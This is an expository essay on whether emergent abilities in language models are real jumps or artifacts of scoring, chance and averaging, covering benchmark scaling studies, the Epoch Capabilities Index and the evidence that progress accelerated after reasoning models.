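Schaeffer and colleagues created a jump by changing how they scored image models. Models that compress and reconstruct pictures improve gradually as they get larger, but when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that scoring can be enough to produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump in language models. The researchers claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages.

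Gaps between model sizes make jumps look sharper too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If we treat each answer as four independent digits, accuracy per digit rose from about 32% to 53% to 95%. The first increase came from roughly one doubling in size and the second from nearly four, so by this rough calculation, accuracy per digit rose less with each doubling during the apparent jump than before it.

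Berti and colleagues are still not convinced that the jumps were artifacts of measurement. If a model answers 2,724 when the correct sum is 9,724, a score based on the number of correct tokens treats the answer as nearly right, although it is off by 7,000. Some of the smooth curves also use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. And on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, performance jumped even with partial credit.

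### A threshold in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same English and Chinese text. The models had 300 million to 32 billion parameters. The researchers plotted performance on 12 benchmarks against training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less.

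On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and two versions of a set of maths word problems), models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. Du and colleagues also scored the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures, and the threshold remained.

Du and colleagues also noticed a problem with the Brier score. It improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets on four-option questions by giving every option a probability of 25%. A model that guesses confidently can therefore improve its Brier score by guessing less confidently, without knowing any more answers. This might explain some of LaMDA's smooth improvement, though Du and colleagues studied different models and tasks.

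Scores on these exams stay flat until the loss falls to 2.2, then climb gradually as it falls further. In the terms used for technological records, this looks more like an acceleration than a discontinuity. It would still surprise a forecaster who had only seen models on the flat part.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most of these studies tested one model of each size. Developers start training from random parameter values and usually shuffle the data. A number called the random seed determines the starting values and the order of the data. If two runs differ only in their seed, any difference in their results is due to chance.

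In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating this with 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that learned to add the longer numbers and a group that largely failed. As the models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

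Chance differences between training runs can turn a gradual trend into a jump on a graph. Suppose 30% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 70% of large ones learn a skill. A researcher who trains one of each may well see only the large model succeed and conclude that the skill requires a large model. Another researcher using different random seeds might see the medium model succeed too.

The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on each answer's worst token instead of exact matches, so individual models really had either learned the skill or failed to learn it. There was also one abrupt change across model sizes, as no run learned to add the longer numbers until the models had three layers.

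In a second experiment, the researchers partly reset a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a knowledge exam. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The low-scoring runs had failed to learn to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so much of the jump came from learning the answer format.

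Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when a skill appears, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In a typical run, the model's probability for the right token stayed tiny for a long time, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The timing depended on the seed, though larger models learned earlier on average.

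The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to make a prediction. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components from just after the jump into the version from just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence of a real change in the model, although the models were small and the tasks very simple.

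A sudden improvement can also reverse. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked a 32-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems where the example answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. The next problem was 68 − 60, so a model that followed the pattern would answer 4 and one that did the arithmetic would answer 8. The model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout training.

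Wen and colleagues saw the same swings in the model's probabilities, which rules out a simple pass mark as the cause. But a steady shift in a language model's internal scores can still produce a sudden change in probability, because the model calculates probabilities from those scores, and with two options the formula is the logistic curve again. The groups that Zhao and colleagues found in the loss, and the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues transplanted, therefore seem stronger evidence than a jump in probability alone.

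How much luck matters for large models is less clear, since few groups can afford to train one repeatedly. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores within 0.5 points of each other. Averaging may partly explain the smaller spread, because good luck on one task can cancel bad luck on another, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

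### Famous open problems

An open mathematical problem is an all-or-nothing test, because a proof either exists or it doesn't. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers the day after the announcement.

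If we score the Riemann hypothesis only by whether anyone has proved it, the score stays at zero for 167 years and then jumps to one. There is no earlier rate of progress to compare with, so we can't say how many years of progress the jump represents. A related measure that allows partial credit is the share of the zeros that mathematicians can prove to be on the critical line. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised that share from about 42%, a record set in 2020, to more than 66% in August 2026. The employee who gave it the task had no mathematical training and left every mathematical choice to the model.

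Anyone following the partial results therefore had three months' warning that AI was making progress near the problem, but couldn't have predicted from them when the proof would come. A proof for 66% of the zeros doesn't mean two-thirds of the work is done, and even a proof for 99% would have left the hypothesis open.

The Navier–Stokes proofs also followed intermediate results. These equations describe fluid flow, and a famous question is whether their solutions can become infinite. Two mathematicians had developed a way to make solutions become infinite with an irregular outside force. In August 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI models, extended this method to smooth forces for two related systems of equations. In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to produce a proof for Navier–Stokes itself with a smooth force. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a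 stronger result on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof.

A success like this is strong evidence of what a system can do. A model can pass a multiple-choice question by guessing, but it has essentially no chance of guessing millions of lines that Lean will accept. We learn much less from the earlier failures, because a system that can almost prove a theorem scores zero, and so does one that can't add. So we can't tell from the proof alone how quickly mathematical ability had been rising.

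Automatic checking also lowers the accuracy a system needs on long tasks. If someone wrote 17 million lines with one error per million and no way to check them, about 17 errors would remain. With Lean, a system can find a faulty step and try again, so its first attempts can be far less accurate than that.

Repeated attempts also help. If one attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success. If each attempt's chance rises to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 63%. Real attempts share many of the same ideas, so repetition helps less than it would if they were independent. Failed attempts don't matter when a proof can be checked, but an assistant dealing with an angry client usually gets only one try.

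The Riemann proof was also partly human work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result reflects their combined ability, so it shouldn't all be attributed to the model.

### Which jumps are real

If a jump disappears when researchers give partial credit to the same answers, it came from the scoring. Most of GPT-3's jump in arithmetic seems to have come from the scoring, with the small number of model sizes also contributing. The threshold Du and colleagues found is harder to explain this way, but it marks only where performance starts to rise. The best evidence for real jumps is the sudden changes in individual training runs, because they show up in continuous measures and, in at least one set of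 experiments, researchers could make the ability appear earlier by changing the model's internals.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that an ability may appear suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually. For example, a model can build up a general method alongside memorised answers, and its performance jumps once the general method dominates. The jump is a real change in what the model can do, but someone who could see the mechanism forming might have predicted it.

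The real jumps in these experiments were also narrow. Learning to continue a sequence of numbers is weak evidence that a model can keep accounts, and Wen and colleagues' model lost and regained a skill while its scores on other tasks barely changed. Showing that a jump on one task was real is therefore not enough to infer general competence.

### Why a scoring jump can still matter

Customers usually want the whole task done, so an all-or-nothing score may be a better guide to a system's value than partial credit. Suppose an employee takes an hour to process a 20-step invoice by hand. Checking an AI assistant's version takes 15 minutes, and if it contains a mistake, the employee has to redo the invoice by hand. At 90% accuracy per step, using the assistant takes an average of 68 minutes per invoice, longer than working without it. At 95% it takes about 53 minutes, and at 99% about 26. The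 assistant could go from wasting time to being worth using without any sudden change in its underlying ability.

Scores on dangerous tasks can jump in the same way. If breaking into a company's network takes 20 correct steps, a system with 70% accuracy per step will almost always fail, and a safety test that counts only complete break-ins will probably record zero. At 95% accuracy per step, the system would succeed more than a third of the time. Testers who also score the individual steps could notice the system improving before it completes any break-ins.

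## How many separate jumps add up to a smooth rise

Even if every jump on a single task were real, the average over many tasks could still rise smoothly, as long as the jumps happened at different times. A toy model shows how this works and when it would fail.

### A hundred office tasks

Suppose an employer tests AI systems on 100 office tasks, from sorting the post to renegotiating the lease. The task thresholds are one point apart on a 100-point ability scale. The chance of success on each task follows the logistic curve with a steepness of 1, so it goes from 10% to 90% as ability rises by about 4.4 points. The best system's ability grows by 10 points a year.

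Each task then goes from 10% to 90% in a little over five months. The employee who handles the lease sees years of failure, a few months of mixed results, and then almost perfect work. The employer, who looks only at the average, sees it rise by 10 percentage points a year, because ability passes ten thresholds a year. Except near the two ends of the scale, the rate of that rise varies by less than one part in a million.

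Even if success on each task went from zero to 100% overnight, rather than over months, the average would climb in steps of one percentage point, about five weeks apart. On a graph covering ten years, most people would take these steps for a straight line.

Now suppose that 40 of the tasks depend on one skill that no system has yet, such as keeping track of a long exchange of letters. These 40 tasks share a threshold halfway up the scale, while the thresholds of the other 60 are still spread evenly. The average rises by only 6 points a year until ability nears the halfway mark. Then success on the 40 tasks goes from 10% to 90% in about five months, which adds 32 points to the average, while the other tasks add almost 3. The average therefore rises by about 35 points in the time a single task takes to go from 10% to 90%.

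The shared jump, including its slow start and finish, adds 40 points, or 6.7 years of progress at the earlier rate. That is less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Half the tasks would have to share a threshold for the jump to be that large.

### How much averaging removes

The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. Suppose there are *N* tasks, and the yearly gain on each has a standard deviation of *s*, a measure of how far it typically strays from its mean. Let *r* be the correlation between the gains on two tasks. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the total gain includes *s*² for each of the *N* tasks and *rs*² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of tasks. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average gain:

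$$\frac{s^2}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\,r\bigr)$$

If the gains on 100 tasks are uncorrelated, the variance of the average gain is *s*²/100, so its standard deviation is a tenth of that for a single task. If the correlation between tasks is 0.3, the variance is 0.307*s*², and the standard deviation is 55% of that for a single task.

For a concrete case, suppose each task has a one-in-ten chance of going from zero to full marks in a given year. The mean gain is 10 points and *s* is 30 points. The standard deviation of the average gain, in points, is then:

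| Correlation between tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

Without correlation, most years bring a gain of between 7 and 13 points. At a correlation of 0.3, the typical deviation is larger than the mean gain. Because scores in this example never fall, this means many years with little gain and an occasional year with a large one.

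When gains on different tasks are positively correlated, adding tasks smooths the average only up to a point. The variance of the average gain can't fall below *rs*², where *r* is the correlation between any two tasks' gains and *s*² is the variance of each task's gain. Even a small correlation matters because there are far more pairs of tasks than tasks. Among 100 tasks there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so a correlation of 0.01 adds almost as much to the total as the tasks' individual variances do.

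The correlation differs between pairs of real tasks, but the formula still holds if *r* is the average over all pairs and all tasks have the same variance. If 40 out of 100 tasks are perfectly correlated with each other and the rest are independent, that average is about 0.16.

### Daily weather and seasonal averages

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a language model's loss falls predictably as developers scale up the model, and that performance across many tasks tends to improve too, while specific abilities can appear abruptly. They compared this to daily weather being harder to predict than seasonal averages.

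One example was GPT-3's leap in three-digit addition. Another came from Google models that write computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the models roughly doubled in size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

The weather comparison works only if the deviations on different days mostly cancel. A large volcanic eruption can cool a whole summer, and averaging over the summer won't remove its effect. One of Ganguli and colleagues' examples may be similar. On the MMLU exams, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, little better than guessing, but the one with 280 billion scored 60%. That score is already an average over 57 subjects, and it still rose sharply. Something that all the exams share, such as the multiple-choice format,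 could have held back every subject at once. But the gap in size is nearly fiftyfold, so we can't tell from these results how sudden the improvement was.

Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) also examines how well people can forecast such scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite it for the findings that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as training computation grows and that forecasting is especially hard before the steep part. As with the 20-step invoices, a system can improve a great deal while its score stays near zero.

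### Skills that arrive whole

A language model's loss is an average over a huge number of small tasks, because predicting the next token may require grammar in one sentence and geography in the next. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used this to explain how a smooth loss curve could consist entirely of jumps.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or "quanta", each of which the model has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a method for adding numbers. The paper also assumes that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that usefulness follows a power law. If we rank the quanta by how often they help with a prediction, the frequency of the *k*th is proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, where α is a positive number that sets how quickly usefulness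 declines.

If each quantum reduces the error by the same amount wherever it applies, the avoidable loss after learning *n* of them is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Here *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain if the model had learned everything. With α at 0.4, learning the hundredth quantum removes about 0.4% of the remaining avoidable loss, and learning the thousandth removes about 0.04%. The model learns each quantum all at once, but the drop is too small to notice on a graph of total loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the avoidable loss falls as the same power of the model's size.

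Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small neural network had to work out whether three particular digits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the hundredth most common made up about one in 1,800. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law.

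The researchers designed this problem to satisfy their assumptions, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not that language has the same structure. They also tracked the loss on individual tokens across different sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it dropped at several.

Michaud and colleagues' theory can explain the gradual cases, because one prediction may draw on several quanta that models learn at different sizes. But a simpler explanation is that much of what models learn isn't discrete, and the researchers say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

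The averaging argument doesn't need the jumps to be indivisible. The office tasks have smooth curves even at the finest scale, and their average behaves the same way. The quantization model adds a reason why some benchmarks jump and others don't. A benchmark's score improves gradually if it relies on quanta that lie far apart in the learning order, and jumps if it relies on one quantum or on several that models learn at about the same time.

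*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) later tested the quantization model and found that it accurately predicts how fast loss falls as models get larger, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network learns its skills one after another. This model seems to fit published results on training steps somewhat better. Both models average over jumps that happen at different times, but they differ in when those jumps happen.

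### Tests since 2025

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but some skills are of little use without others. A system that can't add, for example, gains little from learning to carry a digit. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) tested both independent and shared skills on similar odd-or-even problems. When they trained a network on 64 separate tasks, the loss on each task fell sharply at a different time. The weighted average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task.

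Minniti and colleagues then gave a network 32 tasks, each with one part of its own and one shared by all 32. On one task they tracked closely, the loss fell to a plateau when the network learned the task's own part, then collapsed when it learned the shared part. The network would have mastered any other task at the same moment if the shared part was all it still had to learn. Similarly, a model that lacked only one skill needed for forty office tasks would become able to do all forty when it learned that skill. Minniti and colleagues haven't tested their theory on large language models.

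Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps hidden by a loss curve that had already flattened. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers, split each change in its loss by the direction in which its parameters had moved, and then grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times. About 36% of the groups had a breakthrough after the overall curve had levelled off, and one consisted almost entirely of sums that required carrying a digit. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves revealed no late breakthroughs and no carrying group. They also found sudden changes linked to grammar in a model trained on Wikipedia, but that model had only 40 million parameters.

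There is evidence that larger models learn different skills at different times. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of models from four families, with up to 13 billion parameters. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last skills to appear. Tasks that combined several skills usually appeared after their components. The order was much the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

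Liu and colleagues scored the tasks by exact match, which can create a jump on its own, so their results are better evidence of the order in which skills appear than of how suddenly each one appears. The order is also weak evidence that the skills are independent. If all models learn skills in the same order, anything that speeds up a model's progress will make all its remaining skills appear sooner. The average then rises smoothly because the skills are spread out, not because their causes are unrelated.

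Other researchers have tried to predict scores on individual tasks, with uneven success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend only 39% of the time. Small changes in the experimental setting could alter the trend completely.

In a later experiment, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) forecast accuracy on 66 tasks during training. The usual method, which fits a logistic curve to the average loss, was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, even though it was given the model's true future loss. A neural network given the loss on individual tokens and the first fifth of each run's scores was off by 2.0 points. Its error was about half a point on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a passage, but more than 5 points on BoolQ,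 a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Averaging the loss had evidently removed some of the information about single tasks.

In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) improved their predictions by grouping tasks whose difficulty changed in similar ways with scale. They forecast the groups that scaled predictably and used those forecasts to estimate the full scores. For a model with 70 billion parameters, their average error across eight benchmarks was 1.55%. A group of tasks with similar thresholds still follows an S-shaped curve, but with less noise than any single task in it.

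### The jumps that people hear about

News about AI comes mostly from tasks where scores jumped. Suppose researchers maintain 500 benchmarks, and each has a 2% chance of jumping in a given year. Even if the jumps are independent, there will be about ten a year on average, and the chance of a year without any is about one in 24,000. Someone who reads about a jump nearly every month, and never about the other 490 benchmarks, could easily conclude that AI as a whole advances in leaps.

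Ordinary benchmark histories are more varied. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) distinguishes continuous growth, stagnation, and stagnation followed by a burst. Its example of continuous growth is ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, and its example of a burst after stagnation is PROTEINS, a lesser-known benchmark.

Selection also affects the historical evidence on discontinuities. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made sudden jumps, partly by offering a reward and partly by searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt change. It then examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32% of them. The group treats this figure as a loose upper bound for technological trends in general, because it had looked specifically for jumps. Even in these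 trends, large, robust discontinuities accounted for only 14% of total progress on average.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate survey that found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. The paper assumes that a third of these would count as large and robust under a stricter test, which would lower the share to 8%. Because that assumption is a guess and the two surveys used different definitions, the gap between 8% and 32% gives only a rough idea of how much selection matters.

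Some famous jumps were also smaller than their reputation suggests. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is probably the best-known breakthrough in image recognition. AI Impacts found that its improvement in the error rate amounted to less than ten years of progress at the previous rate, though there were only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

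Researchers' habits, by contrast, may make progress look smoother than it is. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* notes that the best ImageNet scores rose quite smoothly, even though a handful of advances, such as residual connections and better training schedules, account for most of the improvement. It attributes part of the smoothness to researchers all trying to beat the current record. A team whose idea falls just short of the record has a reason to keep adding small improvements until it beats it. If this is right, a smooth curve on one benchmark can hide uneven progress in the underlying ideas, even without averaging over tasks.

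### Why a smooth past is weak evidence

We can't infer from a smooth average that the jumps on individual tasks are independent. Suppose an analyst has ten yearly gains for an average of 100 tasks and knows how variable each task is. If the correlation between tasks were 0.01, a standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it only about half the time. With 1,000 tasks, the same correlation would make the spread of the average more than three times what it would be if the tasks were independent.

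Rare shared jumps are even harder to rule out. If an advance that lifted most tasks at once had a 5% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing none in ten years. In the office model, an analyst who measured the average and the correlation would see no sign of the 40 tasks with a common threshold until ability got close to it.

Pooled measures sometimes show a shared change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress, including an index that combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of them, including the index. The best fit treated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a separate group with a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the jump is less certain than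 the faster progress. But if gains on different tasks were independent, a change of this size would be very unlikely to show up in an index of so many benchmarks.

AlphaGo's victory doesn't settle the matter either. It shows how much performance on one task can change, which helps to estimate *s*, but estimating *r* takes at least two tasks because it depends on whether they improve together. AlphaZero's gains in chess and shogi suggest some correlation among board games, but they don't show whether the same advance would have helped with the post or the lease. To find out, researchers have to measure how gains on different tasks are correlated, especially when a new method arrives.

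## How general capability is measured, and how evenly it has risen

To track progress across many tasks, researchers need a measure that stays useful for years, and few benchmarks do. Most saturate within years or even months, meaning that the top systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. A newer, harder benchmark can't be used to compare older models, because they all score zero on it. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both do almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, while its first two GPT models would both get nothing right on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems, so neither test could rank all four models.

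### Joining old benchmarks to new ones

The solution Ho and colleagues chose is to give every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, all on one scale. They predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* with the logistic curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's ability, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty (the ability at which a model scores 50%), and α<sub>b</sub> is the slope.

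Two benchmarks can be put on the same scale if some models were tested on both. Suppose model A was tested only on an old benchmark and scored 50%, while model C was tested only on a new one and also scored 50%. Model B was tested on both, scoring 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. If both slopes are 1, B's ability is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's. A's ability equals the old benchmark's difficulty and C's equals the new one's, so C is 4 units ahead of A, even though they were never tested on the same question.

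The slopes are unknown at first, and they affect the answer. If the new benchmark had a slope of 2, B would be only 1 unit below it, and C would be 3 units ahead of A. Testing a second model on both benchmarks would help determine the slope. A model that scored 73% on the old benchmark should score about 5% on the new one if the slope is 1, and about 2% if the slope is 2.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, adjusting the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to keep prediction errors small. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models would have done little to link the tests. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the equation does not force progress to look steady over time.

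The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The research group Epoch AI, which computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in this way, therefore sets two scores by convention. It assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. In Ho and colleagues' original units, those models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points.

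An ECI score means little by itself, and the scale has no maximum. The index only suits systems that can attempt a range of tests. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model and warns that very specialised models may get low scores. AlphaGo couldn't get a score, because none of these benchmarks consists of Go positions.

### Whether every point is the same size

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has this property. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but AI measures all record something related to capability, and the relation may be badly distorted. If so, we can say one model is better than another but not how much better, and questions like "is progress accelerating?" have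 no definite answer.

I think the objection is right about where the scale's spacing comes from. On the ECI, two gains are equal if they multiply the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor. That follows from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose mainly for simplicity. Stretching the upper half of the scale and redrawing the curves to match would make a steady rise look like an acceleration, while predicting exactly the same scores.

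Smooth stretching could bend a whole trend, but it would be unlikely to produce a sharp break in one particular season or make one group of models overtake another. Claims that depend only on the order of models hold under any amount of stretching, so they are worth looking for in the record.

### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress from benchmark scores alone. They simulated abilities that rose steadily and then began to rise twice as fast, and generated benchmark scores from them with random noise. When every model's abilities accelerated and the noise was moderate, they detected the change within two to three months. Detection time depended most on the noise level. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

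False alarms were common, though. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

On real scores, the method put a break in April 2024, after which the frontier advanced 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the preset threshold of a twofold change.

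Epoch AI later looked at the same question with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It took the 17 that had set a record and tried 5,000 dates at which a line through their scores might bend. The line fit best with a bend at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The uncertainty is large because only 17 models were used. The 90% intervals run from 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate and from 13 to 18 for the later one, and the bend could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Even after a penalty for its extra parameters, the two-part line fit better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets.

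The best date is a little odd because it falls five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, in September 2024. The method may explain the gap, because Epoch required the two lines to meet, so the fit couldn't include a sudden step. If there was a step in September, the steeper line in the fit would probably start early to reach the higher scores.

### Four measures and eight curves

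Epoch AI's April 2026 study did allow for a sudden jump. Its four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (based on how long tasks take people), and two indexes, one built from several maths benchmarks and the other from WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves. One was a straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which allowed both a step and a change of slope. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepened gradually, from a line with a mild logarithmic curve, through quadratic, power-law and exponential growth, to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

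A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves on data they had held back. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured how far off its predictions were over the following months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the test. They had decided in advance to compare the curves mainly on six-month forecasts. The main conclusions held under all four ways they prepared the data, including one that filled in the gaps between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

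On the three measures that accelerated, several of the steepening curves fit the data almost as well as the separate lines, so it is unclear from the study whether progress sped up once in 2024 or has been speeding up continually. The two possibilities look similar over two years of data, but they would lead to very different levels of ability a few years later.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that this is because of the benchmark's unusual rules. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't recently focused on training models for such conditions. Another possible reason is that the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real change of pace might not show up.

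The result matters because the other three measures rely heavily on maths and programming. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes it convenient to train models on them by trial and error, and AI companies have prioritised them. But WeirdML is a programming benchmark too. If Epoch's explanation is right, progress sped up on the kinds of task that developers trained for, and even within programming it didn't speed up everywhere.

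### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI updated the comparison with data from 1 September 2026. These are some of the models that set a record for their group:

| Model | Release | Type | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | non-reasoning | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | non-reasoning | 130 | set by convention |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | reasoning | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
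| o1 | December 2024 | reasoning | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | non-reasoning | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | reasoning | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | reasoning | 150 | set by convention |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | reasoning | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | reasoning | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | reasoning | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

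The top score among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its data on non-reasoning models end in February 2025 and can't show how quickly such models would have improved since.

We can measure the September 2024 jump using the years-of-progress measure used for Go. o1-mini scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had set the previous record twelve weeks earlier. At the 8.3 points a year Epoch found for the period before April 2024, this gain would have taken about ten months. Subtracting the twelve weeks that had passed leaves a discontinuity of about seven months. If we calculate the trend only from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the record rose by just 3 points a year, the discontinuity is about two years. Even that is far below AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial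 discontinuity.

Every later jump was much smaller. Measured against the 14-point trend, no model that set a record from January 2025 to June 2026 added more than about seven weeks of extra progress.

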